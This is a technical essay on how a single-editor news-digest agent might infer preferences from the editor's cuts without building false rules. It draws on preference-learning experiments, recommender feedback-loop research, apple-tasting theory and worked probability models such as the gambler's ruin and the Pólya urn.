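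Participants who got the baseline or the examples edited the last summary about as much as the first. With rolling preferences, the drafts moved significantly closer to the final versions, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result. All eight participants seemed to have settled on cutting sentences and rephrasing little or nothing. The method also made people wait longer for each draft, which may have driven away those who cared most about the task. Tired participants also improve the score because they change less. The researchers concluded that preference learning had not helped enough to justify its extra computation.

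With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The algorithms were also simplified, with no retrieval of similar past cases, and participants were told not to spend too long on each summary. Adding back the 16 people who hadn't edited the first summary didn't change the conclusions, but the sample was still small. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that learning from edits fails with people. It is better evidence that success with simulated users doesn't carry over to real people, and most of the favourable results for such methods come from simulated users.

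This is partly because GPT-4o's edits were easier to learn from. They were more extreme and more consistent than people's, and fatigue didn't affect them. GPT-4o's revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, and people's averaged 88.

In one list of inferred preferences, the model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it left out the lengths before and after the cut, and later summaries got no shorter. The lists also contained very little about which parts people had removed or why.

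In one case, a participant writing for a children's television programme cut four sentences about a Google research tool to two, mostly by deleting details such as release dates. From this one edit the model inferred eleven preferences, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery. The original draft had no imagery to remove, but the prompt had asked the model to infer preferences from changes the user had made "or not made". The participant's actual instructions were to make the segment exciting and fun to listen to. This is an example of a *misread preference*, a stored preference that gives the wrong reason for an edit or applies it too widely.

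### The draft steers the editor

Even a careful editor starts from what the agent wrote. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticize learning from edits for this reason in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. In their example, an agent wrongly believes that a user likes question-and-answer texts and summarizes an article about hot dogs that way. The user, played by a language model, wants a style for young children and simplifies the words, but leaves the questions in place. The same user includes no questions when it writes a summary from scratch, so the edit makes the agent's mistake look like the user's choice.

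In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some alone and produced others by editing an AI draft until it sounded like them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but by an automatic measure of style, the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. The participants nevertheless judged the edited texts to be just as representative of their own style as what they wrote alone.

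Both cases concern style, but a digest also involves choosing topics. Gieber's wire editors are a useful comparison because each got his agency news only from the Associated Press. When Gieber asked what kinds of news they would emphasize, the overwhelming answer was "none". Their papers printed about half of what the agency sent, in roughly the same mix of categories. Gieber concluded that the agency was the real selector. But the editors may have been content with the mix, so this doesn't prove that the supply shaped their judgement.

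Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues propose learning from texts that the user writes without seeing a draft. In their method, PROSE, the agent does the same task independently, compares its text with the user's, revises its description of the user's preferences, and tries again, up to five times. The agent then splits the description into separate claims, checks each against several of the user's earlier texts, and drops those with too little support. This removed claims that fitted only one text, such as "include personal details about characters".

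PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER on a scale from 0 (no knowledge of the user) to 100 (knowledge of the true preferences). The check against earlier texts contributed less than two of those points. Showing the model the user's past texts worked better on average than PROSE, and combining the two worked best. GPT-4o played the user throughout the main experiment, with assigned preferences such as blatant sarcasm. The researchers also adapted CIPHER to learn from complete texts instead of edits, so the 33-point gap isn't evidence that writing samples beat edits. They base that claim on the argument about steering.

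Gröner and Chiou object that making people write from scratch would probably make the product worse to use. For a digest, back issues may offer an easy way around this. If the editor produced them by hand before the agent took over, they show which topics the editor chose without being influenced by a draft. This evidence goes out of date as interests change, but it can at least contradict a note that the editor has no interest in transport.

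### How far one cut should move the agent

The agent can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a cut should count. It gives each explanation a starting weight, multiplies that weight by the chance of a cut if the explanation were true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for a digest. The calculation is valid only if exactly one of the four explanations is right.

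| Explanation for cutting the bus item | Starting weight | Chance of a cut if true | Product | Weight after one cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted topic | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Too long | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Duplicate of earlier news | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Weak source | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.61, so the probability of "unwanted topic" is 0.18 divided by 0.61, or about 0.30. The cut has made that explanation more likely, but the odds are still more than two to one against it. An agent that writes "does not want this topic" at this point treats a 30% probability as a certainty.

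Suppose the agent later includes another transport story, this time short, new and well sourced, and the editor cuts that too. The other three explanations are unlikely to account for this cut. If the chance of the cut is 0.9 when the topic is unwanted and 0.1 otherwise, the weight of "unwanted topic" rises from 0.30 to (0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1), or about 0.79. If the editor keeps the story instead, the weight falls to about 0.05.

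The second item's characteristics matter more than the number of cuts. If the second story had the same possible faults as the first, with the same chances of a cut, cutting it would raise the weight only to 0.41. Getting past 0.79 would take six such cuts in all. Twenty deleted bus stories may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem if all twenty were long rewrites of press releases.

The result also depends on the starting weight. If "unwanted topic" starts at 0.02 and the other three explanations share the rest in the same proportions, the first cut raises it to 0.03 and the informative second cut raises it only to 0.24. White's wire editor, who wrote "never use" on few of his rejected stories, may have been closer to this case. Leaving out a real possibility, such as lack of space, also makes all the remaining explanations look more likely than they are. The exact numbers therefore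 deserve little trust, and any that a language model supplied would be guesses. But whatever the numbers, a single ambiguous cut should leave several explanations plausible, and only a different kind of item can separate them.

### A procedure for recording cuts

A note such as "reason unknown" can start a fuller procedure for the notes file, though nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. *Record the cut as an event.* The agent stores the deleted text with its length, source and position, the length of the whole issue before and after editing, and any recent items on the same story. If the editor made several changes, each gets its own entry. Jeong and colleagues divide edits in this way, by the single intention behind each change, though with silent cuts the agent has to guess where one intention ends and the next begins.
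2. *Keep the rival explanations.* The entry lists every explanation that fits, and always includes "reason unknown". The agent strikes one out only when the facts rule it out. For example, it can drop "duplicate" if the digest has never covered the story and the editor hasn't seen it elsewhere, but the agent can rarely know the second part.
3. *Set the narrowest scope that fits.* After one cut, this is usually the individual story. The agent doesn't offer the same bus-subsidy news again, and goes on treating transport as before.
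4. *Widen the scope only on further evidence.* The next step up might be bus subsidies in general, then buses, then transport. Each step needs a cut that the narrower explanation can't account for. If the editor keeps an item that the wider rule would have excluded, the scope shrinks again.

After issue 14, the entry might read: "The editor cut item 7, a 140-word story on rural bus subsidies based on one press release. Issue 13 had a similar story. The reason may be repetition, length, source, topic, space, or something unknown. This entry applies only to this story."

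The agent should record unchanged items as "unedited", not "approved". An unchanged item deserves more weight if the editor corrected the paragraphs before and after it, because the editor probably read it too. The agent can learn almost nothing from an item in an issue that went out untouched two minutes after the draft arrived.

The procedure makes the agent slow to learn. At five cuts per topic a year, an editor who really has no interest in transport may have to delete transport stories for months before the agent stops offering them. Each deletion takes a few seconds, and an editor who finds them tiresome can stop the stories at any time by writing one sentence in the notes file.

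## Which recommender feedback loops apply to a single-editor agent

Careful recording of cuts reduces the number of false notes, but some will still get into the file, and the notes determine what the editor sees next. Recommender researchers have studied this kind of feedback loop for more than a decade, using theory, simulations and records of real users. Their results conflict on some points, and much of the work concerns systems in which thousands of users share one model. The mechanisms that need only one user apply most directly to the digest.

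### When exposure changes interest

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) gives the fullest theory of these loops. It models a single user and separates two effects that people often confuse but that can occur independently. It uses *filter bubble* to mean that the system shows a limited selection, and *echo chamber* to mean that the user's interest in something rises or falls because they keep seeing it. The editor is in a filter bubble if the digest agent wrongly drops transport, and in an echo chamber if they start to care more about housing because every issue leads with it.

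In the model, the user's interest in item a at step t is a number μ_t(a), which is high if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can be one article or a whole category. At each step the system shows a few items and the user reacts. The reaction updates the system's estimate of the user, and it may also change the user's interest. Jiang and colleagues then ask how far interests can move from where they started, measured as

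‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ_a (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² ).

Interest is *weakly degenerate* if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later shrinks again (lim sup = ∞). It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance eventually stays above any limit (lim = ∞). Each condition must hold with probability one.

Jiang and colleagues look for the conditions by considering one item that the system shows repeatedly. Each showing changes the user's interest in the item, μ_t, by a partly random amount: μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t is noise.

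- *Weak degeneracy* needs a threshold μ°. At or above it, interest must always have some chance of rising, P(f > 0) > 0. At or below it, interest must always have some chance of falling, P(f ≤ 0) > 0. These chances must also vary smoothly with the level of interest.
- *Strong degeneracy* needs two more conditions. No single step may exceed some fixed size c. And the average step must be greater than some ε > 0 once interest is high enough, and less than −ε once it is low enough.

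Almost any noisy process meets the first set of conditions. The second set is an assumption about people, roughly that liking an item leads them to like it more and disliking it leads them to dislike it more. In the simplest version of the model, μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b, interest grows exponentially if k is positive. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the system shows the item. An editor who tires of housing after the third story in a month has a negative k.

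In this model, a user's interest in something they never see doesn't change. The theorems therefore don't cover the transport stories the agent has stopped showing, and finding how fast an agent loses a topic requires a different calculation.

### Five ways to choose the next items

Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user was more likely to click on items that interested them more. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by δ, and not clicking on a displayed item changed it by −δ. Each item's δ was drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The table lists the five selection rules by how fast the user's interests degenerated.

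| Speed | Rule | How it picks five items |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal oracle | Knows every δ and picks the highest |
| 2nd | Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and picks the highest |
| 3rd | Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item, given the clicks so far, and picks the highest |
| 4th | UCB (upper confidence bound) | Estimates click rates, adds a bonus for items it has rarely shown, and shows new items first |
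| Slowest | Random | Picks blindly |

Under every rule except random choice, the selection quickly narrowed to the five items whose clicks reinforced interest the most. Better knowledge of the user sped this up, because an oracle that always shows the current favourites keeps getting clicks on them, and each click further strengthens the user's interest in them.

Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item in this simulation goes to infinity, but their theorem supports this only for items with a positive δ. About half of the items have a negative δ. For these, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, so interest keeps returning towards zero. This does not affect the measured ranking of the five rules.

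The researchers then added random noise to the oracle's choices. A little noise sped up degeneration, as they had argued it could, because the system now sometimes showed items outside its fixed top five, and some of these had a larger δ than the favourites they replaced. Degeneration slowed again only when the noise increased further. Random variation therefore does not necessarily protect the user. But the model also counts every large change of interest as degeneration. If the digest agent tries a transport story and the editor gradually becomes enthusiastic about the subject, the model's distance measure goes up, even though the editor may be delighted.

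The other remedy is a growing candidate pool. With a fixed pool, the system must show at least one item indefinitely, and interest in that item may degenerate. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. In the simulations, random choice stopped degeneration even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, and UCB nearly did. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested because they kept selecting the same top-ranked items.

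An agent that writes a weekly digest stores its preferences by topic, in notes such as "not interested in transport", and the same twenty topics come back every week. Because the pool of topics doesn't grow, getting a hundred new stories each week and using ten doesn't make the digest safe by this standard.

### How popularity feeds on itself

Popularity bias works differently because it needs a crowd, whose ratings of a popular film lead a shared model to recommend it to still more people. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, put this into a formula. Let P be the average popularity of the items in the data and P + θ the average popularity of what the system recommends. If the data hold N ratings and users accept K recommendations, the new average is

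(N × P + K × (P + θ)) / (N + K) = P + Kθ / (N + K).

Suppose the items in 1,000 ratings have an average popularity of 50, the recommended items average 60, and users accept 100 recommendations. The overall average rises to about 50.9, and the next round starts from there. Because the formula assumes a positive θ, it explains how an existing bias grows but not where the bias came from. If the recommendations were no more popular than the data, θ would be zero and the average would not change.

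Mansoury and colleagues tested this on about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Over 20 simulated rounds, all three algorithms they tried recommended more popular films on average, and recommended a smaller share of the films to anyone. The users' recorded tastes also moved away from their starting point, and did so more for women (28% of the users) than for men. The researchers stress that only the system's picture of the users changed, since the simulation didn't model their actual tastes.

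*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) had earlier separated the effect of retraining from the effect of recommending. It simulated 100 users with fixed preferences, so that each system could be compared with ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, similar users' choices became slightly too alike and then recovered. When the system retrained at every step on data it had helped produce, their choices became more alike than under ideal recommendations, without a matching gain in how much users benefited. Users who benefited least also tended to be those whose choices had converged most. Among random pairs of users, content filtering, the method closest to the digest agent, homogenized choices less than the other methods did, but still more than ideal recommendations.

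*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) still gives essentially this account of popularity. For the individual user, though, the evidence is much less clear.

### Do recommendations narrow what one person consumes?

The best-known contrary result also comes from MovieLens. GroupLens (2014), the research group behind the site, reported a study led by Tien Nguyen that followed real users over time. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. They compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any. Both the recommendations and the films users rated became narrower over time, but users who took recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them. People chose their own group, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still,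 the result shows that narrowing need not come from the recommender.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) suggests that users' choices can narrow because trying one item also teaches them about similar items. In its example with four items, a user who expects nothing special from any of them tries one and values it at 0.5. The user now expects 0.25 from each of its two neighbours and 0.125 from the more distant item, so the next choice is probably a neighbour. Users who dislike risk stay even closer to what they know. A recommendation can break this pattern by showing users that a distant item is good. But because everyone gets similar information, users become more alike even as each one's choices widen.

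Jiang and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured Facebook users' choices separately from the ranking algorithm and found that the choices did more to create echo chambers. Flaxman, Goel and Rao found that online services were associated with more political polarization but also with more exposure to the side that users liked less.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used real Amazon purchase histories to simulate two years of shopping under seven recommenders. The more often shoppers followed recommendations, the more evenly each shopper's purchases were spread across items, but in most cases overall sales became concentrated on fewer products.

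Four months later the team qualified the first finding. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues tested eight recommenders on Amazon and the music service Last.fm, tracking diversity month by month instead of only comparing end results. Each person's consumption became less varied over time in every setting, so they call the earlier gains in diversity illusory. Following recommendations more often raised the starting level of diversity but did not stop the decline.

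The decline also appeared when the simulated users followed no recommendations at all, so it is hard to attribute to the recommender. It may partly reflect how the simulation generates independent choices. Of the options a user considers, 40% are items popular with everyone, 40% are items the user has often chosen before, and only 20% are new to the user, so users will repeat earlier choices. On this reading, the 2026 result resembles the MovieLens study from 2014, in which people's choices also narrowed without help from recommendations.

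How much recommenders concentrated users' choices on the same items depended on the market. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of sales from 0.71 to 0.95 as users went from ignoring its recommendations to always following them. The coefficient is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few products take all the sales. On Last.fm, the changes were mild. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) lists fixed datasets, simulations and mathematical models as the field's main methods. None of these shows what the same person would have chosen without the recommender, which helps explain why the dispute continues.

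The contrary evidence is only partly reassuring for the digest. MovieLens users who ignored recommendations could still search the whole catalogue, but the editor sees ten stories and has no list of the other ninety, so the agent does most of the choosing. The evidence does mean that a shrinking range of topics isn't enough to prove the agent is at fault, because an editor who picked stories by hand might also settle into a few topics after a year.

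### What carries over to the digest

The table matches the conditions behind these loops with the digest agent. Its last column covers tests on agents with memory, whatever their task.

| In a recommender system | In the digest | Tested with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Users react only to what they see | The editor reacts to ten of a hundred items | It follows from the design; researchers have studied the same gap for stored memories |
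| Past reactions decide what users see next | Notes decide what the agent picks | Yes, but not with notes inferred from cuts |
| Exposure changes what users want | A year of issues may change the editor's interests | No known test with an editor |
| Many users share one model | There is one editor, unless agents share notes or training | No known test of narrowing |
| Popular items get more exposure | The model has default choices, and some notes come up often | Partly, in other tasks |
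| The data hold thousands of reactions or more | The agent gets about 500 a year, of which 100 are cuts | No known test over a year of real edits |
| Users judge a finished item | The agent also writes the item | No known test of the effect on topics |

The first two rows are enough for a feedback loop. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) explains that reused memories can change an agent's behaviour even though the model's weights stay fixed. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that an evaluator's bias passed from stored experiences to later agents, mainly through the memories' content and less through retrieval. The effect was detectable when 20% of the memories carried the bias. Neither paper used a person's edits, but both suggest that a false sentence in the notes file does harm even if retrieval works perfectly.

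#### Popularity without a crowd

With one editor, no story can become popular with other users, so popularity bias in the strict sense doesn't arise. It could arise if a company gives all its agents a common notes file, or trains one model on everyone's edits. Suppose four editors cut transport stories and a fifth wants them. Rules drawn from the majority could remove transport from the fifth editor's digest, much as the majority's ratings shaped women's profiles in the MovieLens simulation. This is conjecture. Language models also don't necessarily amplify popularity. In *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* (2024), popularity bias fell when a recommending agent and a simulated user exchanged feedback over several rounds.

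A single editor's agent can still make a related mistake with its own counts. Suppose the editor kept 60 of the 80 housing stories the agent showed and all four of the transport stories. Ranking topics by the number of stories kept puts housing far ahead, mostly because the agent showed more housing stories. Ranking by the share kept would avoid this, though four stories are little evidence.

The model's own defaults are another counterpart. Tan and colleagues asked six models open-ended questions ten times each, without any memory, and each model averaged only 2.3 to 3.7 different answers per question. They had kept only questions that drew varied answers in a pre-test. If a model's news choices are similarly repetitive, the digest will lean towards certain stories before the editor has cut anything. The experiment didn't test choosing from a list, and picking from a hundred items may produce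 less repetition than answering from scratch.

The closest structural match to popularity bias is in how some agents retrieve memories. One influential design, Generative Agents, scores each memory by recency, importance and relevance, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains. According to *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025), this scoring favours recently accessed memories, and another system, MemoryBank, strengthens a memory each time the agent recalls it. Once an agent retrieves a memory, it is therefore more likely to retrieve it again, just as a popular film gets more ratings. This makes a high retrieval count as ambiguous as a film's popularity, which, as Stoecker and colleagues point out, may come from quality or from the system itself.

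#### Which notes deserve credit

An agent could try to correct for this by scoring its notes according to results. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that score memories of past experiences this way. After a task with reward r, the score Q of each retrieved memory changes by α(r − Q), where α is the learning rate, and all other scores stay the same. This is one-sided feedback again, and it left many memories with little or no feedback. Making the agent explore more gave feedback to more memories, but the agent did worse at its tasks. Weakly relevant memories got credit for successful runs because they had been present. In the digest, an unedited issue would similarly raise the score of every note the agent had used, including the false one about transport.

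*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that a log of results often isn't enough to determine a memory's value. Suppose an agent has four notes and always retrieves two. If we add 0.1 to the supposed value of every note and subtract 0.2 from the result expected without notes, the prediction for every run stays the same. We can therefore learn from the log at most which notes are better than others, not whether any of them helps, and more runs of the same kind don't change this. Behnam found no determined value in any of 55 configurations across 14 standard memory benchmarks. CIPHER with k = 5 has the same problem once its history is long enough to supply five entries every time. Varying the number of notes retrieved from run to run removes this obstacle. In the four-note example, one run with a single note and one with three are enough if the log already contains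 every pair.

#### Few signals, and one person who gives them

An editor who reacts to 500 items a year gives more feedback than the average user in the MovieLens data, who rated about 166 films. But the agent lacks the million ratings from other users that help a recommender guess why someone disliked a film. It has to guess from the language model's general knowledge instead, and it can turn a plausible guess into a rule after a single cut.

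The editor's interests probably change much more slowly than the agent's notes. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, where initial interests ranged from −1 to 1, one reaction moved interest by at most 0.01. At 25 items per topic a year, interest in a topic could move by at most 0.25 a year, and the digest would need 50 years to collect the simulated user's 25,000 reactions. That step size is an assumption of the simulation, so it is weak evidence about real editors. But the agent can add a note such as "not interested in transport" in a single run. In the digest's first year, a filter bubble created by the agent is therefore a more likely problem than an echo chamber in the editor's own interests.

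A film stays the same whoever recommends it, but an agent that writes its own items can make a story look better or worse, and its notes affect how it writes. Suppose the agent has correctly noted that the editor wants every item kept to two sentences. That may be enough for a story on housing prices but make a complicated rail dispute impossible to follow. The editor cuts the rail story for that reason, and the agent wrongly notes that the editor doesn't want transport stories. Nobody appears to have tested how often this happens.

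The digest agent learns only from its editor, so one clear correction can outweigh everything in the file. This gives the editor a clear advantage over the user of a shared recommender. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) let simulated MovieLens users accept every recommendation until their selections narrowed, then tried to widen one user's selection by changing only that user's ratings. Three kinds of attempt failed, including high ratings for films far from anything the user had seen.

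The editor first has to notice that something is missing. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a political news recommender that showed readers the interests it had inferred and let them adjust these. Compared with a conventional interface, it helped readers realize they were in a filter bubble. What they then read depended on their own preferences, and some may prefer a narrow selection even when they know it is narrow.

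## Choosing what to surface after a cut

An agent that records every cut correctly can still narrow the digest, depending on how it picks the next items. The two models below calculate how this happens under two simple rules for an idealized agent, and nobody appears to have checked them against a running digest.

### A rule that loses good topics

Suppose the agent counts keeps and cuts for each topic, and continues to surface a topic while it estimates that the editor keeps at least half of its items. At the start it treats every keep rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After k keeps and c cuts, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

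(k + 1) / (k + c + 2).

This is at least one half exactly when the number of keeps, k, is at least the number of cuts, c, so the agent drops a topic the first time its cuts outnumber its keeps. The counts then stop changing, so the decision is permanent.

Let p be the true chance that the editor keeps an item on the topic, the same for every item. The lead of keeps over cuts starts at zero, goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p. The agent loses the topic if the lead ever reaches −1. Call the chance of this q. Either the editor cuts the first item, or the editor keeps it and the lead later falls by two. Each fall of one has chance q, so a fall of two has chance q²:

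q = (1 − p) + p × q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p. If p is above one half, q = (1 − p)/p, because the lead tends to grow and may never fall below zero. If p is one half or less, q = 1, so the agent is certain to drop the topic eventually. This is the gambler's ruin problem for a gambler who starts with one coin and plays against a bank that can't run out.

The chance of losing a topic for good is therefore 0.43 if the editor keeps 70% of the topic's items, 0.25 at 80% and 0.11 at 90%. The digest's editor keeps 80% of items overall. If that rate holds for each of the twenty topics, the agent eventually loses five of them on average, even though the editor likes all twenty equally. The chance that it loses none is about 0.003.

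At p = 0.8, the editor cuts a topic's first item with probability 0.2, and these first-item cuts account for four fifths of all losses. The agent can try every topic once in two issues of ten items, and by then it has dropped four topics on average.

This doesn't show up in the edit log. The editor keeps 80% of the items on the remaining fifteen topics too, so they still cut two items an issue. If some topics really are unwanted, the number of cuts even falls. Suppose the editor keeps 80% of the items on fifteen topics and 30% on the other five. The agent eventually drops all five unwanted topics and, on average, 3.75 of the wanted ones. With items spread evenly over the topics in use, cuts fall from 3.25 an issue to 2, even though the editor wanted over 40% of the dropped topics.

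This rule drops topics more slowly than the agent that stopped covering transport after one deleted bus story. If an agent dropped every topic at its first cut, a topic whose items are kept 80% of the time would have less than a 0.4% chance of lasting 25 items. Such an agent would have almost nothing left to write about within about a year, so a usable agent has to ignore or soften some of its notes.

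### Apple tasting

Bad luck with the first few items can make the agent drop a topic that the editor usually keeps, and the mistake becomes permanent because the agent gets no feedback on items it leaves out. If the editor also judged those items, the same rule would do little harm. A topic with an 80% keep rate that had just fallen to a lead of −1 would return to zero after 1.7 more items on average, and the agent's estimate would eventually settle at 0.8.

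Computer scientists call this kind of learning problem *apple tasting*. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem about a packaging plant, where a learner judges apples by appearance and can find out whether one is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) sets out the general model of accepting or rejecting items under one-sided feedback. Spam filters have the same problem because users often don't check the emails a filter has hidden (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023, *Apple Tasting*).

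The original work includes a way to convert an ordinary learner, which sees the right answer every time, into one that copes with one-sided feedback. Suppose the ordinary learner wrongly accepts at most M₊ items and wrongly rejects at most M₋. According to Raman and colleagues, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes over T items is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

Wrong rejections do more harm than wrong acceptances because the harm grows with the number of items. Suppose an editor either always or never wants a given topic, and there are 5,000 candidates in a year. A learner that accepts each topic until the editor rejects it will wrongly accept at most 20 items and never wrongly reject one. A learner that rejects each topic until it learns that the editor wants it would also make at most 20 mistakes with full feedback, but with one-sided feedback its bound rises to 2√(5,000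 × 20), or about 632. These are upper limits for an unrealistically consistent editor, and they ignore the digest's limit of ten items an issue. Still, they are a good reason to assume that the editor wants a topic until evidence shows otherwise.

In apple tasting, a learner gets feedback only on the items it accepts, so it can recover from a mistaken rejection only by occasionally accepting an item it expects to be bad. STAP, one of the original algorithms, does this at random, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains. Nearly all later methods also relied on randomness until *Deterministic Apple Tasting* provided the first widely applicable deterministic learner.

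Real editors are inconsistent, and Long and colleagues left open how well a learner can do when the answers are noisy. Raman and colleagues showed that it can still learn, making at most 3√(L × T × log T) more mistakes than the best fixed rule over T candidates. No learner can guarantee fewer than √(L × T/8) extra mistakes. L measures how complicated the possible tastes are, and equals 20 if the editor might want any combination of the twenty topics. For 5,000 candidates, the two limits are roughly 2,800 and 110 extra mistakes, too far apart to help anyone design a digest.

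In most of this work the learner must judge items in the order they arrive, but the digest agent can see the whole pool. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) covers the case where the learner chooses which item to judge next, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. If the editor's verdicts follow a consistent rule, the number of mistakes over n items can stay constant or grow no faster than log n, roughly as √n, or in proportion to n, depending on which rules are possible.

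An agent that can choose the order in which it shows stories still can't always avoid mistakes. Suppose a pool of 100 stories covers ten topics with ten stories each, and the editor wants one topic or none. The agent can try a story from every topic and get up to ten rejections, or it can skip a topic and risk missing ten stories the editor wanted. Either way it risks about ten mistakes, which is the square root of the number of stories in the pool.

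### An optimistic start

The simplest repair to the keep-or-drop rule is to change the agent's starting assumption. Statisticians often describe beliefs about a rate with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b). Starting from Beta(3, 1) amounts to adding two imaginary keeps to the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the agent's estimate becomes (k + 3)/(k + c + 4). The agent now drops a topic only when cuts outnumber keeps by three instead of one, so the chance of loss is ((1 − p)/p)³.

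| True keep rate | Loss with Beta(1, 1) | Loss with Beta(2, 1) | Loss with Beta(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At a keep rate of 80%, two imaginary keeps reduce the expected number of topics lost out of twenty from five to about 0.3. They help because they favor keeping a topic. With Beta(10, 10), the agent would start with far more imaginary evidence, but half of it would be cuts. The agent would still drop a topic the first time real cuts outnumbered real keeps, so it would lose as many topics as with the uniform prior.

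The drawback of the Beta(3, 1) prior is that unwanted topics stay longer. If the editor cuts 80% of a topic's items, the agent drops the topic after five items on average, compared with 1.7 under the uniform prior. The editor therefore makes fewer than three extra deletions per unwanted topic, which seems a good trade-off. Beta(3, 1) is less suitable for an editor with very narrow tastes, or where each unwanted item takes a long time to check.

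Keeping better records also lowers the chance of loss. The model counts every cut against the topic, though a cut may have been about length or repetition. Under the uniform prior, the chance of loss is the rate of counted cuts divided by the rate of keeps. If the agent can correctly attribute half of the cuts to something other than the topic and leaves them out of the count, the chance falls from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

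There is a reasonable case for not worrying about lost topics at all. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies bandit problems, in which a chooser repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees the reward only for that one. It tests a greedy algorithm that tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. It also describes a variant, similar to the digest rule, that stays with one arm until its average falls below a threshold and then moves to a new one.

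Greedy algorithms can abandon the best arm after an unlucky start, but in simulations with many arms, they earned more reward than standard methods that explore deliberately. When they dropped a good arm, another of about the same quality usually remained. With 8 arms instead of 300, the greedy algorithm did substantially worse.

If an agent is judged only by how many items the editor keeps, it can lose five of twenty equally popular topics and score the same as before. That is fine if the editor only wants ten items worth keeping, but not if the digest is supposed to cover policy news, since a housing story can't replace a transport story for readers who need to know about both.

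### A lopsided digest without a single cut

In the second model, the editor cuts nothing. The agent chooses each new item's topic in proportion to how many items on that topic the editor has kept, on the assumption that the editor will want more of the same. Suppose there are two topics, housing and transport, and the memory starts with one kept item on each.

The first new item is equally likely to be about housing or transport. If it is about housing, the memory then holds two housing items and one transport item, so the next item is about housing with probability 2/3. If that item is also about housing, the probability rises to 3/4, and so on. The chance that the first ten new items are all about housing is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. The chance is the same for transport, so the agent picks a single topic ten times in a row with probability 2/11.

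This process is a *Pólya urn*. In the usual version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn with balls of two colours, then puts it back with another of the same colour. After n draws, any particular sequence with j housing items has probability j!(n − j)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(j!(n − j)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly j housing items is 1/(n + 1) whatever j is, and a year with no housing news is as likely as a year with an even split.

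In the long run, housing's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one topic ends up with at least 75% of the items, and a fifth of the time, with at least 90%. An auditor reading the memory would probably conclude that this editor cares about housing, even though the editor has expressed no preference and the agent has misread nothing.

With twenty topics that start with one item each, the average share is 5%, but the largest topic's long-run share averages 18% and the smallest topic's averages 0.25%. In a year of 500 items, that is about 90 items for the largest topic and about one for the smallest.

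The rule becomes more extreme when the editor has real preferences. If the editor keeps 90% of transport items and 80% of housing items, and only kept items enter the memory, transport's share eventually approaches 100%, though very slowly. Most editors with such a slight preference would not want a digest about transport alone.

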